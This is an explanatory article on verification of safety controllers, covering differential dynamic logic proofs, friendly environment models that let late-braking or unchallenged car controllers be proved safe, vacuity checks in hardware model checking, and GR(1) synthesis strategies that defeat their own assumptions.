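# Safety proofs and simulator tests when the modelled environment adapts in the controller's favour

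## What a safety proof says about a controller and its surroundings

A controller is the part of a system that chooses the system's actions, such as the software that decides when a car brakes or a valve opens. Its environment is everything it does not command, such as other drivers, pedestrians and obstacles. To get strong evidence that a controller is safe, engineers can describe the controller and its environment mathematically and prove that nothing in the description ever leads to an accident. The description of the environment is called the environment model, and the proof covers the controller only when it is combined with that model.

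*On proving that an unsafe controller is not proven safe* (Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues, 2024) describes a car that never brakes and modelled obstacles that always move out of its way. No run of the model contains a collision, so a proof that the car is safe can be correct at every step. On a real road, the same car would hit a stalled lorry in its path. The fault lies in the friendly environment, meaning an environment model that omits behaviours it should allow, so that the controller's bad actions do no harm in the model.

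### The control loop

Models of this kind repeat one short cycle. The environment acts (an obstacle takes up a position, say), the controller reads the situation and picks an action such as an acceleration, and then physics runs: the car moves under that acceleration for at most a fixed time before the cycle begins again. Without one component, the ordinary driving software whose requests the safety controller may override, the claim that Selvaraj and colleagues set out to prove fits on a line:

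init → [(env; ctrl; plant)*] guarantee

Here "init" stands for the starting conditions and "plant" for the physical system. The star means any number of cycles, and the square brackets mean "after all runs". The whole formula means that if the starting conditions hold, every run of the cycle, however long, ends in a state where the guarantee holds. Since a run may stop at any moment, the car is safe throughout. The notation comes from differential dynamic logic, which is used for systems that mix software decisions with continuous motion. The theorem prover KeYmaera X checks proofs in this logic.

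"Safe" is therefore a claim about all runs of a model, so it matters which runs the model includes. To describe an obstacle, the modeller lets its position take any value and then adds a test. A run that fails the test is excluded and counts neither for nor against the controller. Assumptions about the environment thus work by removing runs. If they remove every run, the safety claim is vacuously true, whatever the controller does.

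A safety proof covers infinitely many runs, which nobody can check one at a time, so the prover needs a loop invariant, a condition that holds at the start, still holds after each cycle and implies the guarantee. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) uses the example of a water tank that must never overflow. The level is x and the maximum is m. The controller acts at least once every ε seconds and may set a net inflow of at most (m − x)/ε. The invariant is that x lies between 0 and m. In one cycle the inflow adds at most (m − x)/ε × ε = m − x, which is the room left in the tank, so the level never exceeds m, however many cycles run. The controller does not have to enforce the lower limit, because the modelled physics forbids a negative level. That assumption is harmless here because a real tank cannot have a negative level either.

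### Sound rules and a sound conclusion

A proof system is sound if it proves only true statements, and there is good evidence that differential dynamic logic is sound. Platzer (2024), in *Hybrid Dynamical Systems Logic and Its Refinements*, reports that KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for this logic, depends on a trusted core of only a few thousand lines of code, and that its calculus has been proved sound in two other theorem provers, Isabelle/HOL and Coq. An error in the proof rules is therefore unlikely to be the reason the never-braking car gets its certificate. The mistake comes afterwards, when someone infers "the car is safe" from "every run of the model is safe".

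Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, distinguish an abstract guarantee, which is a property of the model, from an operational guarantee, which is a property of the real system in its real surroundings. A theorem prover can establish only the abstract guarantee, which carries over to the real system if the assumptions hold for the particular deployment. Mitsch and Platzer write that "all bets are off" where the real system departs from the model, and they name unrealistically strong assumptions about other agents as one cause of such departures.

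Few of the assumptions that researchers state concern other agents. Li and colleagues extracted 423 assumptions from 104 papers published between 2014 and 2024 and labelled each by subject. More than half of the labels (53.8%) concerned the modelling of the system itself. The environment and other agents accounted for 7.1%, and human behaviour for even less. These shares are low partly because the survey left out research on how people interact with such systems. But it did cover control, verification and runtime assurance, the fields where an engineer would look for a proof that a vehicle is safe.

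Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, draw a similar distinction for software that AI agents write. A test suite may pass a program that breaks its requirements somewhere inside the model. They call this the evaluation gap, and a sound proof closes it. The proof does not close the model gap, which is the gap between the model and the world. Whether a model omits something important depends on what lies outside it, so no reasoning inside the model can settle the question, and a larger model only raises it again. They allow exceptions for closed problems. An 8-bit adder, unlike traffic, has a finite list of inputs, and a model can contain them all, at least if arithmetic is the only concern. They add that deployment may itself change how users behave. This point matters most for a controller that works among people, because the controller then alters the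 surroundings against which engineers tested it.

### Who chooses, and in what order

A modeller rarely knows what another road user will do next, but can leave the choice open, which logicians call nondeterminism. In Platzer's example, another vehicle may accelerate or brake. The proof rule for an open choice requires the controller to be safe in both cases, regardless of their probabilities. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) takes the same approach to an obstacle that may or may not slow down. The proof must cover all of the environment's choices because the controller cannot decide them. If one safe case were enough, the proof would hold even if the controller were safe only when the other driver made the favourable choice.

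The order of the choices matters as much. Suppose a car goes or waits, and a pedestrian crosses or stays. If she is at the kerb and the car has enough room to stop, it hits her only if it goes and she crosses. If she is already in the car's lane and too close for it to stop, "going" means steering round her through the next lane, and "waiting" means braking in its own lane. The car then hits her if it goes and she crosses, or if it waits and she stays. If she is at the kerb but the car is too close to stop, it hits her if she crosses, whether it goes or waits.

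| Situation | Goes, crosses | Goes, stays | Waits, crosses | Waits, stays | Strongest claim that holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the kerb, room to stop | collision | safe | safe | safe | Some car action is safe against every pedestrian action |
| In the lane, no room to stop | collision | safe | safe | collision | For every pedestrian action, some car action is safe |
| At the kerb, no room to stop | collision | safe | collision | safe | Some pair of actions is safe |

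The claims sound alike, and each implies the one below it, but they support different guarantees. "For every pedestrian action, some car action is safe" helps a car that sees the pedestrian move and can still respond. It doesn't help a car that must commit first, because the safe action depends on what the pedestrian does next. "Some pair of actions is safe" means only that the car and pedestrian could avoid harm by luck. To guarantee safety, a car that commits first needs one action that is safe whatever the pedestrian does, and only the claim in the top row says that such an action exists.

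Another claim to watch for is that, whatever the car does, some pedestrian action avoids a collision. This holds in all three rows, even for a car that never brakes. It makes the pedestrian responsible for avoiding the accident, and proving it gives no information about the controller.

It can be hard to tell from the control loop whether the controller or the environment moves first. Within a cycle, the environment acts and the controller responds, which seems to favour the controller. But the car carries its speed into the next cycle, so a driver who accelerates now has in effect chosen before the next pedestrian does.

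Platzer uses a toy car to show how much the conditions of a safety proof depend on who makes each choice. The car must not pass a point m, and it has two gears, one that applies an acceleration A and one that brakes. If the choice of gear is open and both gears must be safe, the proof requires A to be negative, so that the car slows down in either gear, and enough distance for each. If the controller picks the gear, the proof requires only enough distance to brake. If the choice of gear is open again but the side that wants safety decides how long the car moves, the proof requires only that the car has not already passed m, because that side can let zero time pass. All three theorems are correct, but the last would be worthless on a road, where nobody can stop time.

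### Why every proof needs assumptions

The "for all" in a safety proof cannot cover every conceivable behaviour of the environment. If an obstacle may appear directly in front of a moving car, no controller can avoid it, so every controller, good or bad, fails in a model that allows this. The modeller therefore rules some behaviour out. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a workshop report, describes the resulting "assumption/guarantee" style as a fundamental pattern of specifications. The assumption states what the modeller takes the environment to do, and the guarantee states what the controller must ensure when the assumption holds.

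Engineers can also keep the assumptions weak and promise less. Mitsch and colleagues prove that their robot never collides with a stationary obstacle. For moving obstacles, they at first assume only a top speed and guarantee passive safety, which means that the robot is standing still if a collision happens. A robot can meet this requirement and still stop where others can't avoid hitting it. A stricter property, passive friendly safety, requires the robot to leave others enough room to avoid a collision ("friendly" here describes the robot, not its environment). To prove this property, the modeller must also assume a minimum braking power and a maximum reaction time for the obstacles.

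Nothing the robot does can change those assumptions. A friendly environment may rest on an assumption that looks just as modest, for instance that obstacles never appear too close for the car to stop. But "too close" depends on the car's speed, so as the car accelerates, the model permits only obstacles that are further away. The prover still checks every permitted position, but the car's speed determines which positions are permitted. Modelling the obstacles as nondeterministic does not by itself stop the car from ruling out dangerous positions by driving faster.

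Environment models differ in how they respond to the controller. Some do not respond at all. In a replay of recorded traffic, for example, pedestrians follow their recorded paths whatever the car does. An opposing model produces the worst behaviour for the controller that the assumptions permit, which corresponds to the "for all" reading. A realistic model includes some people who step back from a fast car and others who never notice it, while in a favourable model everybody steps back.

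A controller that is safe against an opposing environment is also safe against any real behaviour within the same limits, so the modeller need not know how people actually react. But such a controller has to be cautious, and a car that treats every person at the kerb as about to jump into the road may hardly move in a city. This gives engineers a good reason to model reactions, but doing so is risky. Real people often do give way, so a model that assumes they will can match most of what an observer sees at a crossing and still be wrong about a pedestrian who is looking at her phone.

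### Four kinds of evidence

Each kind of safety evidence uses the environment model differently. In a deductive proof, the model is a formula, which a reader can at least inspect. In synthesis, an algorithm builds the controller from an assumption about the environment and a guarantee the controller must meet. Platzer describes this as solving a game against the environment. Unlike a person writing a controller, who usually means it to drive well, the algorithm may return any strategy that wins the game as written, including one that wins by leaving the environment no permitted move.

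A statistical guarantee is based on data rather than the formula. Conformal prediction, for example, uses past prediction errors to construct a region that contains the next outcome with a chosen probability. Li and colleagues use it to illustrate an assumption that links the model to the world, namely that observations in operation follow the same distribution as the calibration data. If people respond to how a controller drives, a new controller that drives differently can break this assumption.

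In a simulator test, the environment is a program or a learned network, and the evidence is a record of what happened when the controller ran in it. Mitsch and colleagues point out that tests and simulations can reveal bugs but cannot show that none remain, because they cover only the scenarios tested. When a simulator models people, its assumptions about how they respond to the controller may also be spread across code or network weights, where reviewers cannot read them directly as they could a line of logic.

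## Two modelling errors that let a faulty controller be proved safe

A deductive proof states its assumptions about the environment explicitly, but even a careful reader can miss their effect. *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues, 2022) describes two such errors in a model of a car that must stop for obstacles. In 2024 they extended the analysis to a published model of a railway system. An exploiting controller passes because its unsafe actions force the modelled environment to adapt in its favour. An unchallenged controller passes because the assumptions already rule out every dangerous case, so the model stays safe whatever the controller does. In both cases, the theorem prover KeYmaera X accepts a proof that is correct for the model, even though the controller would hit a real obstacle.

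### The loop and its tests

The model is the control loop described earlier, with the ordinary driving software put back in:

init → [(env; aux; ctrl; plant)*] guarantee

The environment step, env, sets the position of an obstacle in the lane. The driving software, aux, requests an acceleration, and the modellers assume only that the request stays within set limits. The safety controller, ctrl, then runs a check called "ok". It passes the request on if the check succeeds and brakes hard otherwise. Finally, plant moves the car for at most T seconds. Engineers can swap in any driving software that respects the limits without redoing the proof, because the proof is meant to establish that ctrl alone keeps the car safe.

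Both env and aux choose an arbitrary value and then apply a test, written ?P, which deletes the run if the condition P is false. In the proof, the test becomes an implication:

[?P] φ ↔ (P → φ)

To prove that φ holds after every run of the test, the prover only has to show that φ holds when P is true, and has nothing to prove when P is false.

In *How to Model and Prove Hybrid Systems with KeYmaera*, a tutorial for an earlier prover in the same family, Quesel, Mitsch and colleagues (2015) give modellers the rule that a test should fail only where the real system could not have gone. The car model breaks this rule in a way that is easy to overlook.

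### An exploiting controller, in numbers

Let x be the car's position, v its speed and c the position of the obstacle. The driving software may request an acceleration of at most A, and its nominal braking rate is b. The safety controller can brake somewhat harder than b. The guarantee is x ≤ c, meaning the car never passes the obstacle.

The environment may put the obstacle anywhere, as long as the car could still stop in front of it at the nominal braking rate:

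c − x ≥ v²/(2b)

This looks reasonable, because it seems to rule out only obstacles that no controller could avoid. The safety controller's check asks whether the car could pass the obstacle during the next cycle, even at full acceleration:

c − x ≥ vT + AT²/2

Selvaraj and colleagues work through one cycle. The car is standing at 0 m, the obstacle is at 1 m, a cycle lasts 1 second, A is 2 m/s² and b is 3 m/s². The driving software requests 1.8 m/s². The check compares the 1 m available with 0 × 1 + 2 × 1²/2 = 1 m. It passes, and the car accelerates.

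| | At the start | One second later |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the car | 0 m | 0.9 m |
| Speed | 0 m/s | 1.8 m/s |
| Distance to an obstacle at 1 m | 1 m | 0.1 m |
| Distance needed to stop at 3 m/s² | 0 m | 0.54 m |
| Obstacle positions the assumption permits | 0 m or further | 1.44 m or further |

(The paper's own calculation uses a speed of 2 m/s in the last step, which changes the distances but not the outcome.) To stop in the remaining 0.1 m, the car would have to brake at 16.2 m/s², which an ordinary car's brakes and tyres cannot do, so the controller has made a collision unavoidable. But the model contains no collision, because the assumption no longer permits an obstacle at 1 m. In the next cycle the environment has to move the obstacle at least 0.44 m down the road, even if it represents a stalled lorry.

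Unlike the car that never brakes, this one brakes, but too late. A reviewer who saw it brake in the model might well be reassured.

The proof uses the guarantee itself, x ≤ c, as the loop invariant. If the check passes, the car can't reach the obstacle within the cycle. If the check fails, the car brakes at more than b, and the environment has just left it enough room to stop by braking at b. The invariant holds in both cases, so it holds for any number of cycles. The argument works because the environment gives the car enough room to brake at the start of every cycle, however the car got there.

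The modeller deleted the runs in which no controller could save the car, but Quesel and colleagues' rule allows deleting only runs that could not happen. The difference is harmless as long as the controller does not help make a situation hopeless. Here the controller drives into a hopeless situation, and the test then deletes that run, which is evidence of the controller's fault.

A runtime monitor, which compares the real system with its model during operation, would notice the broken assumption only after the unsafe acceleration.

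### The definitions and Theorem 1

To rule this out, Selvaraj and colleagues first specify which changes in the environment must always be possible. They define these with a relation R, where R(e, e′) means that the environment may change from the value e to e′. For the car, they choose c ≤ c′, so an obstacle may stay where it is or move further away.

An environment is friendly with respect to R if, in some state, its test blocks a move that R contains. In the example, R contains "stay at 1 m", and the test blocks that move when the car is at 0.9 m and moving at 1.8 m/s.

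The definition of an exploiting controller has two parts. Write s for the state of the car and inv for the invariant. The whole loop body preserves the invariant:

γ: for all s and e, inv(s, e) → [env; aux; ctrl; plant] inv(s, e)

Yet for some state that satisfies the invariant, and some move in R, the rest of the loop can break it:

for some s, e and e′: inv(s, e) and R(e, e′) and ⟨aux; ctrl; plant⟩ ¬inv(s, e′)

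Angle brackets mean "after at least one run", and ¬ means "not". The second formula omits env, so it describes what would happen if the environment made a move in R without having to pass the test. Suppose the obstacle stays at 1 m and the safety controller brakes at 4 m/s². The car then needs 0.405 m to stop and comes to rest at 1.305 m, beyond the obstacle. The controller is exploiting because it is safe only when the environment acts in its favour.

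The remedy is to prove one more condition along with the safety claim:

ρ: for all s, e and e′, inv(s, e) ∧ R(e, e′) → ⟨env⟩ (e = e′)

In words, whenever the invariant holds, the environment has at least one run that makes each move in R. By Theorem 1, if γ and ρ are both valid (true in every state), the invariant is strong enough to prevent exploitation.

By ρ, the environment can make any move in R from any state that satisfies the invariant. By γ, every run of the loop body preserves the invariant, including the runs that begin with such a move. The driving software, the controller and the physics must therefore preserve it after every move in R, which contradicts the second part of the definition. Selvaraj and colleagues proved the theorem in KeYmaera X with the formulas left as placeholders, so it holds for any model with this four-part loop.

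### Why the invariant must imply the assumption

If the environment must be free to stay as it is, ρ holds only if every state in the invariant also satisfies the environment assumption. The weak invariant x ≤ c does not meet this condition, because it includes a car at 0.9 m doing 1.8 m/s with an obstacle at 1 m, which violates the assumption. KeYmaera X proves that ρ fails for this invariant.

The natural repair is to use the assumption as the invariant:

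v² ≤ 2b(c − x)

This means that the car can still stop before the obstacle. ρ holds, because a car that can stop before one point can also stop before any point further away. But γ fails. The invariant holds at the start, since 0 ≤ 6 × 1, while a second later it would require 3.24 ≤ 6 × 0.1 = 0.6, which is false. The faulty controller does not preserve the strong invariant, so its safety proof fails.

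No invariant can satisfy both γ and ρ, cover the starting state and imply the guarantee. Such an invariant would prove the car safe against an obstacle that never moves, but in the worked example the car collides with one.

People and programs are likely to try the weak invariant first, since it is just the guarantee. Finding an invariant is a well-known bottleneck in verification, and researchers are building tools that search for one automatically. Selvaraj and colleagues warn that, for some models, a search guided only by the guarantee may not be enough.

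### A check that looks two steps ahead

The corrected controller must have room for the next cycle at full acceleration and then room to brake from the speed it would have reached:

c − x ≥ vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2b)

With the same numbers, the right-hand side is 0 + 1 + 4/6, or about 1.67 m. Only 1 m is available, so the controller refuses the request and the car stays where it is. The environment assumption is unchanged. This time γ and ρ both hold with the strong invariant, and the controller is proved safe in the sense an engineer would expect, at least for obstacles that stay put or move away.

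The corrected check is cautious because it uses the largest acceleration the driving software could request, whatever the software actually requests. From a standstill 1 m from the obstacle, the car could accelerate at up to about 1.37 m/s² for a second and still stop in time, but the controller rejects even these accelerations.

The corrected controller can also be proved safe with the weak invariant x ≤ c. A proof that uses this invariant therefore doesn't show whether the controller is good or bad, and the controller may still be fine when ρ fails. This also creates a problem for the 2024 definition, under which a controller is exploiting if some invariant satisfies both parts of the definition. For the corrected controller, x ≤ c is such an invariant, because the loop preserves it but it allows states where a fast car is right behind an obstacle and can't brake in time. Taken literally,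 the definition therefore classifies the corrected controller as exploiting too. The 2022 definition avoids this by referring to the particular invariant used in the proof, which makes exploitation a fault of the controller and its proof together.

Control engineers call the strong invariant the maximal control invariant set, meaning the largest set of states within which some choice of inputs can keep a system forever. For a car that can brake at b, Selvaraj and colleagues show that a published formula for this set reduces to v² ≤ 2b(c − x), the same condition that Theorem 1 suggested. Similar formulas exist for single-input systems up to fourth order, so an engineer could take a candidate invariant from control theory instead of guessing. The set depends on what the brakes and engine can do, not on what the controller chooses, so the engineer still has to prove that the controller keeps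 the car inside it.

### Letting the environment do nothing

A simpler repair is to add a default case to the environment step:

env ∪ ?true

The symbol ∪ allows either branch. The test ?true never fails and changes nothing, so the obstacle can always stay where it is. In the worked example, the model now includes the run in which the car reaches 0.9 m and the obstacle remains at 1 m. That run ends in a collision, so the faulty controller cannot be proved safe.

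Selvaraj and colleagues show that if R includes staying put and γ and ρ are valid, then γ remains valid after the modeller adds the default case. Conversely, a loop that still preserves its invariant with the default case added does not depend on forcing the environment to move. Doing nothing is the right default for a stalled lorry. A moving vehicle may need a more complicated default, such as braking at a stated rate, which gives the modeller new chances to make mistakes.

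The more general condition also has a weakness, because a person has to choose R. If R is empty, ρ is vacuously true and Theorem 1 offers no protection. If R contains every conceivable move, ρ fails for any usable invariant, since the environment is not allowed to place an obstacle behind the point the car has reached. A sensible choice lies between these extremes and depends on the application. The relation c ≤ c′ covers only obstacles that stay put or move away, so a model can satisfy ρ while leaving out a pedestrian who steps closer to the car. A reviewer therefore has to examine R as critically as the assumption it is meant to check.

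### An unchallenged controller

Suppose we keep the environment and the faulty check, but also assume that the driving software never requests an acceleration that would take the car further in one cycle than its current braking distance, v²/(2b). We also assume that any request that would bring the car to a halt within the cycle is for full nominal braking. Because the environment always places the obstacle at least a braking distance away, the car can't pass it, whichever branch the safety controller takes. The proof therefore succeeds without establishing anything about the controller.

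At 9 m/s, for example, the braking distance is 81/6 = 13.5 m. The driving software may accelerate at its maximum of 2 m/s², because the car then covers only 10 m during the cycle. If the obstacle was as close as permitted, the guarantee holds at the end of the cycle with 3.5 m to spare. But the car is now travelling at 11 m/s and needs about 20 m to stop, so the model again depends on the obstacle moving away.

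Under the added assumption, the driving software may not request any positive acceleration when v is 0, because the braking distance is then also 0. The car starts stationary, so it never moves in this model, and the theorem proves only that a stationary car does not drive into anything.

A proof that the vehicle can reach its destination would expose this failure. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026), which applies KeYmaera X to a controller from the Autoware driving software, includes such a proof. It proves safety with a loop invariant and also shows that a control strategy drives the vehicle to its target. No strategy could do that for the parked car, but the exploiting car can move and could pass such a test.

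A common sanity check is to prove that at least one run exists and ends safely. This catches contradictory assumptions, which rule out every run. It doesn't catch the error in the parked-car model, which has many runs, all of them safe.

### Deleting the controller

A better test is to remove the safety controller from the loop and try the proof again:

χ: for all s, e and a, inv → [env; aux; plant] inv

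If χ is valid, the rest of the model preserves the invariant without the controller, so the original proof is not evidence that the controller is correct. Selvaraj and colleagues call a controller challenged if χ fails in some state, which means that the invariant can be violated when the controller is removed. In the parked-car model with the weak invariant, KeYmaera X proves χ, which exposes the fault.

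In a large model it can be hard to prove that χ fails, because the environment, the driving software and the physics all interact. Theorem 2 splits the task in two. It uses a version of the invariant that also mentions an acceleration a. For the car, inv(x, v, c, a) says roughly that the car will still be able to stop after one cycle at a. If a is full nominal braking, it reduces to v² ≤ 2b(c − x). The condition to prove is

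ψ: for some s, e and a₁, inv(s, e, a₁) ∧ ⟨env; aux⟩ (¬inv(s, e, a) ∧ ⟨plant⟩ ¬inv(s, e, a₁))

Here a₁ is a fixed reference action (full nominal braking in the example), and a is the action the driving software requests. The formula means that the car starts in a state from which it can stop, that the environment and the driving software can then produce a dangerous request, and that the physics does not cancel the danger. By Theorem 2, the controller is challenged if ψ is valid. If the proof attempt fails, the split also helps the engineer see which part of the model is too restrictive.

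The numbers from the exploiting example satisfy ψ for the corrected model. The car stands at 0 m with the obstacle at 1 m, and the driving software requests 1.8 m/s². If the controller allowed this, after one second the car would need 0.54 m to stop but have only 0.1 m left. The corrected controller intervenes to prevent the collision.

One such case is enough for Theorem 2, so a model could exclude nearly every dangerous situation, keep a single easy one and still satisfy ψ.

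In the three versions of the car model, the weak invariant is x ≤ c, and the strong one is v² ≤ 2b(c − x).

| Model | Invariant | Extra condition | Valid? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting controller | weak | none | yes | the environment gives way |
| Exploiting controller | weak | ρ | no | the invariant is too weak |
| Exploiting controller | strong | ρ | no | the controller breaks the invariant |
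| Unchallenged controller | weak | none | yes | the assumptions do all the work |
| Unchallenged controller | weak | χ must fail | no | the invariant survives without the controller |
| Corrected controller | weak | none | yes | the controller is safe, but this proof cannot show why |
| Corrected controller | weak | ρ, and χ must fail | no | the invariant is too weak |
| Corrected controller | strong | ρ, and χ must fail | yes | the controller is needed and keeps the car safe |

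Without the extra conditions, all three models pass. With them, only the corrected controller does, and only with the strong invariant.

### The European Train Control System

Selvaraj and colleagues also tried their conditions on a model that was not designed to fail. It describes the European Train Control System, a standard for keeping trains apart, and Platzer and Quesel proved it safe in 2009. A radio block controller gives each train a movement authority, which includes an end point and a speed limit beyond that point. An onboard unit brakes the train when it gets too close to the end point for its speed.

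In the analysis, env is the radio block controller, aux is a speed supervision unit, ctrl is the onboard unit and plant is the train's motion. The relation R allows the end point to stay where it is or move further along the track. KeYmaera X proved both ρ and ψ, so the published proof has neither of the two faults with respect to this R.

The formulas show why the train can't exploit its environment. When the radio block controller issues a new authority, the model tests it against the old one:

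d₀² − d² ≤ 2b(e − e₀)

Here e₀ and d₀ are the old end point and speed limit, e and d are the new ones, and b is the train's braking rate. The test does not include the train's position or speed, so nothing the train does can shrink the set of authorities the model permits. In the car model, the corresponding test contains x and v, and the controller influences both. Finding such variables in an environment test is a quick warning sign, but it does not prove that anything is wrong, because the corrected car model uses the same test safely.

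Selvaraj and colleagues call the train result unsurprising, since Platzer and Quesel had derived their invariant from what the train's brakes could achieve. The evidence for the method is one car example in three versions and one railway model that was probably sound already, which is not enough to estimate how often published proofs contain either fault. The theorems cover only these two faults, in models with the four-part loop. If the modeller overstates the braking rate or forgets that roads can be icy, the car can still crash even when both conditions hold.

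### Vacuous proofs in hardware verification

Hardware engineers encountered a problem similar to that of the unchallenged controller in the 1990s. They use model checkers, programs that explore the states of a design to check whether a property holds. A typical property is "every request is eventually followed by an acknowledgement". If the modelled environment never sends a request, the property holds for any design, including one that can't acknowledge anything.

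*Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (Gurfinkel and Chechik, 2010) quotes a 1997 report from IBM's research laboratory in Haifa, which found that about 20% of specifications typically passed vacuously in the first formal verification runs of a new hardware design. The IBM researchers said each vacuous pass pointed to a real problem in the design, its specification or its environment. The figure is old and comes from chip design, so it can't serve as an error rate for proofs about vehicles. But it shows that vacuous passes were common at the first attempt even among experienced engineers with good tools.

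The usual test for vacuity is to replace part of the property and run the checker again. In the example, an engineer can replace "is eventually followed by an acknowledgement" with "false", so that the property holds only if no request ever occurs. If it still holds, the original result did not depend on the acknowledgement.

This test can also raise false alarms. Suppose a traffic light must eventually turn green whenever a sensor detects a car, and the light changes at regular intervals. The property holds whatever the sensor detects, so the test reports vacuity even though the light behaves as required. Chechik, Gheorghiu and Gurfinkel, in *Finding Environment Guarantees*, therefore test the model instead of the property. They delete the rules for the component under analysis, let its outputs take any values and run the checker again. If the property still holds, the environment alone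 guarantees it. Either the property was never about the component, or there is an error in the environment model or in how the engineer wrote the property. This method resembles the test of deleting the safety controller, but came fifteen years earlier.

Chechik and colleagues applied it to a model of TCAS II, the system that tells airline pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They treated the pilot's own aircraft as the component and the other aircraft as the environment, and checked four properties. All four held in the full model, and three still held with the component deleted. One of the three was that an aircraft may not switch directly from climbing faster to descending faster. The modellers had simplified away much of the logic that computes the advice given to the pilot, so the other aircraft effectively determined that advice, even though the property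 sounds like a requirement on the collision avoidance logic. Other researchers had already used this model in a published verification study.

The extra check, which deletes the component, took between 4 and 6 seconds per property, compared with 21 to 41 seconds for the full model. Chechik and colleagues suggest running it before the main verification. Their simple implementation handles only properties that must hold on all paths, but ordinary safety requirements have that form.

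Commercial tools now report vacuous proofs too. Siemens, which sells a property checker for chip designs, advises engineers to fix any properties reported as vacuous, restore all the input constraints and run the tool again. If the tool then reports sound properties as vacuous, Siemens lists over-tight constraints and bugs in the specification as likely causes.

Deleting the safety controller from the model does not reveal whether it is exploiting. In the exploiting car model, the driving software may request full acceleration half a metre from an obstacle. Without the safety controller, the car hits the obstacle and the proof fails, so the controller counts as challenged. An engineer who ran only the deletion test would conclude that the controller works. Finding out that it brakes too late would require ρ or a default case.

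Engineers can also check a specification for vacuity before any design exists. In *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity*, Fisman, Kupferman and colleagues call a specification inherently vacuous if every system that satisfies it does so vacuously. They prove that this happens exactly when the specification is equivalent to a simpler version that looks stronger. For example, "if busy, eventually grant, and if not busy, eventually grant" means the same as "always eventually grant". They conclude that no single definition of vacuity is best for all purposes, and their framework lets the user choose one. They expect it to be most useful where an algorithm builds the system directly from its specification, because the specification is then all that a person writes.

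## Synthesised controllers that make the environment break its assumptions

In reactive synthesis, an algorithm either builds a controller from a specification of assumptions and guarantees or reports that none exists. The controller is correct by construction, so it needs no separate safety proof. A person might write a controller like the late-braking car's by accident, but a synthesis tool can produce one systematically, because making the assumptions fail is often easier than meeting the guarantees.

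### Three ways to win

In each round of the game that the algorithm solves, the environment sets the inputs, such as a button press or the position of an obstacle, and the controller responds with outputs. The game never ends, and the controller wins if the whole run satisfies

assumptions → guarantees

This formula is false only when the assumptions hold and the guarantees fail, so the controller also wins when both fail. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, compare the controller to a coach who promises the team's owners a win as long as no player gets injured. The coach can keep the promise by training hard, or by injuring a player in the last few minutes.

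Their technical example is a system that receives requests (r) and issues grants (g):

(GF r ∧ G(r → X(¬r W g))) → G(r → X g)

G means "at every step", F "now or later" and X "at the next step". The formula ¬r W g means that no request comes before a grant does. The assumptions are that requests keep coming forever and that nobody repeats a request before receiving a grant. The guarantee is that a grant comes one step after each request.

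A controller can meet its specification by never granting a request, even though granting requests is its only duty. After the first request, the environment is not allowed to send another until it receives a grant, so the requests stop. Because this violates the assumption that requests keep coming, the specification counts as met.

Bloem and colleagues argue that correctness in this sense, which is all the plain implication secures, is only one of four goals for a good system. They illustrate two of the others with a flight control system designed for fewer than 100 planes arriving at once. When the 101st plane arrives, the assumption fails, and a correct controller may stop serving planes altogether. A system that is not lazy would keep its guarantees as far as possible, for example by responding a little more slowly. A system that never gives up would also try to handle all the planes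 even when it cannot be sure of succeeding, since they are unlikely to all signal emergencies at once. The fourth goal is to cooperate, by allowing or helping the environment to fulfil its assumptions.

### What a stricter reading prevents

Synthesis from arbitrary formulas of this kind can take time doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Many tools therefore accept only a restricted form called GR(1), short for Generalized Reactivity of rank 1, which covers many practical requirements and takes much less time to solve. A GR(1) specification contains conditions on the starting state, safety conditions that must hold at every step, and liveness conditions that must come true infinitely often. A safety condition fails at a definite step, but a liveness condition can't be said to have failed at any step because the awaited event might still happen.

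Several GR(1) tools apply a stricter rule than the plain implication. The controller must keep its safety guarantees for as long as the environment keeps its safety assumptions, even if a liveness assumption fails in the end. This blocks the trick in the example, because "a grant at the next step" is a safety guarantee. A controller that withholds the grant breaks this guarantee at a definite step, while the environment has broken no safety assumption. Tel Aviv University's guide to Spectra, a specification language and toolset for synthesis, justifies the stricter rule on the grounds that the resulting controllers usually do more to meet their guarantees.

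The protection disappears if the guarantee requires only that a grant comes eventually:

G(r → F g)

The controller can now postpone the grant forever without violating any requirement at a particular step. The requests stop as before, so the liveness assumption fails and the controller wins.

In this version the stricter rule still protects safety, but the user loses progress. The outcome can be worse if the controller is able to force the environment to break a safety assumption, because the controller's own safety guarantees then lapse too. In a discretised version of the late-braking car, the assumptions are that the obstacle never moves and that the car always has room to stop. The car can make it impossible for both to hold by accelerating towards the obstacle. The environment then breaks an assumption before the car reaches the obstacle, so the controller has already satisfied its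 specification when the car crashes.

### Two robots in a maze

*Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) shows a standard tool producing such a strategy in a maze with three columns and two rows. Walls separate the upper and lower cells of the left and right columns, so a robot can change rows only in the middle column. The controlled robot starts in the lower right corner and must keep visiting that corner and the upper left one. The environment's robot starts in the lower left corner and moves first in each round. On its turn, each robot may stay in place or move one cell into a free cell.

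If the other robot could do anything, it could stay in the middle column for ever and make the task impossible. The specification therefore assumes that it keeps visiting two corners of its own, the lower left and the upper right. Each trip between them takes it through the middle column and out again, so it can't block the column for ever.

A sensible strategy is to wait in the lower right corner until the other robot has moved to the upper row, and then enter the lower middle cell. Once the other robot has reached the upper right corner, the controlled robot goes up and across to the upper left. The return trip works the same way.

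The GR(1) tool slugs returned a different strategy. If the other robot sets off immediately, the controlled robot waits for it to reach the upper row, then moves into the lower left corner and stays there for ever. Otherwise, the controlled robot drives into the middle column and stays there for ever. Either way, the other robot can no longer reach one of its corners, so the assumption fails and the controller wins. The robots do not collide, but the controlled robot never visits the upper left corner, which was half of its task.

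### Keeping a way open

Majumdar and colleagues propose an extra requirement called non-conflictingness. At every point in every run, the environment must still have some way of continuing that fulfils its liveness assumptions, though it need not take it. In the maze, the other robot may delay for ever, as long as the controlled robot has not blocked its way.

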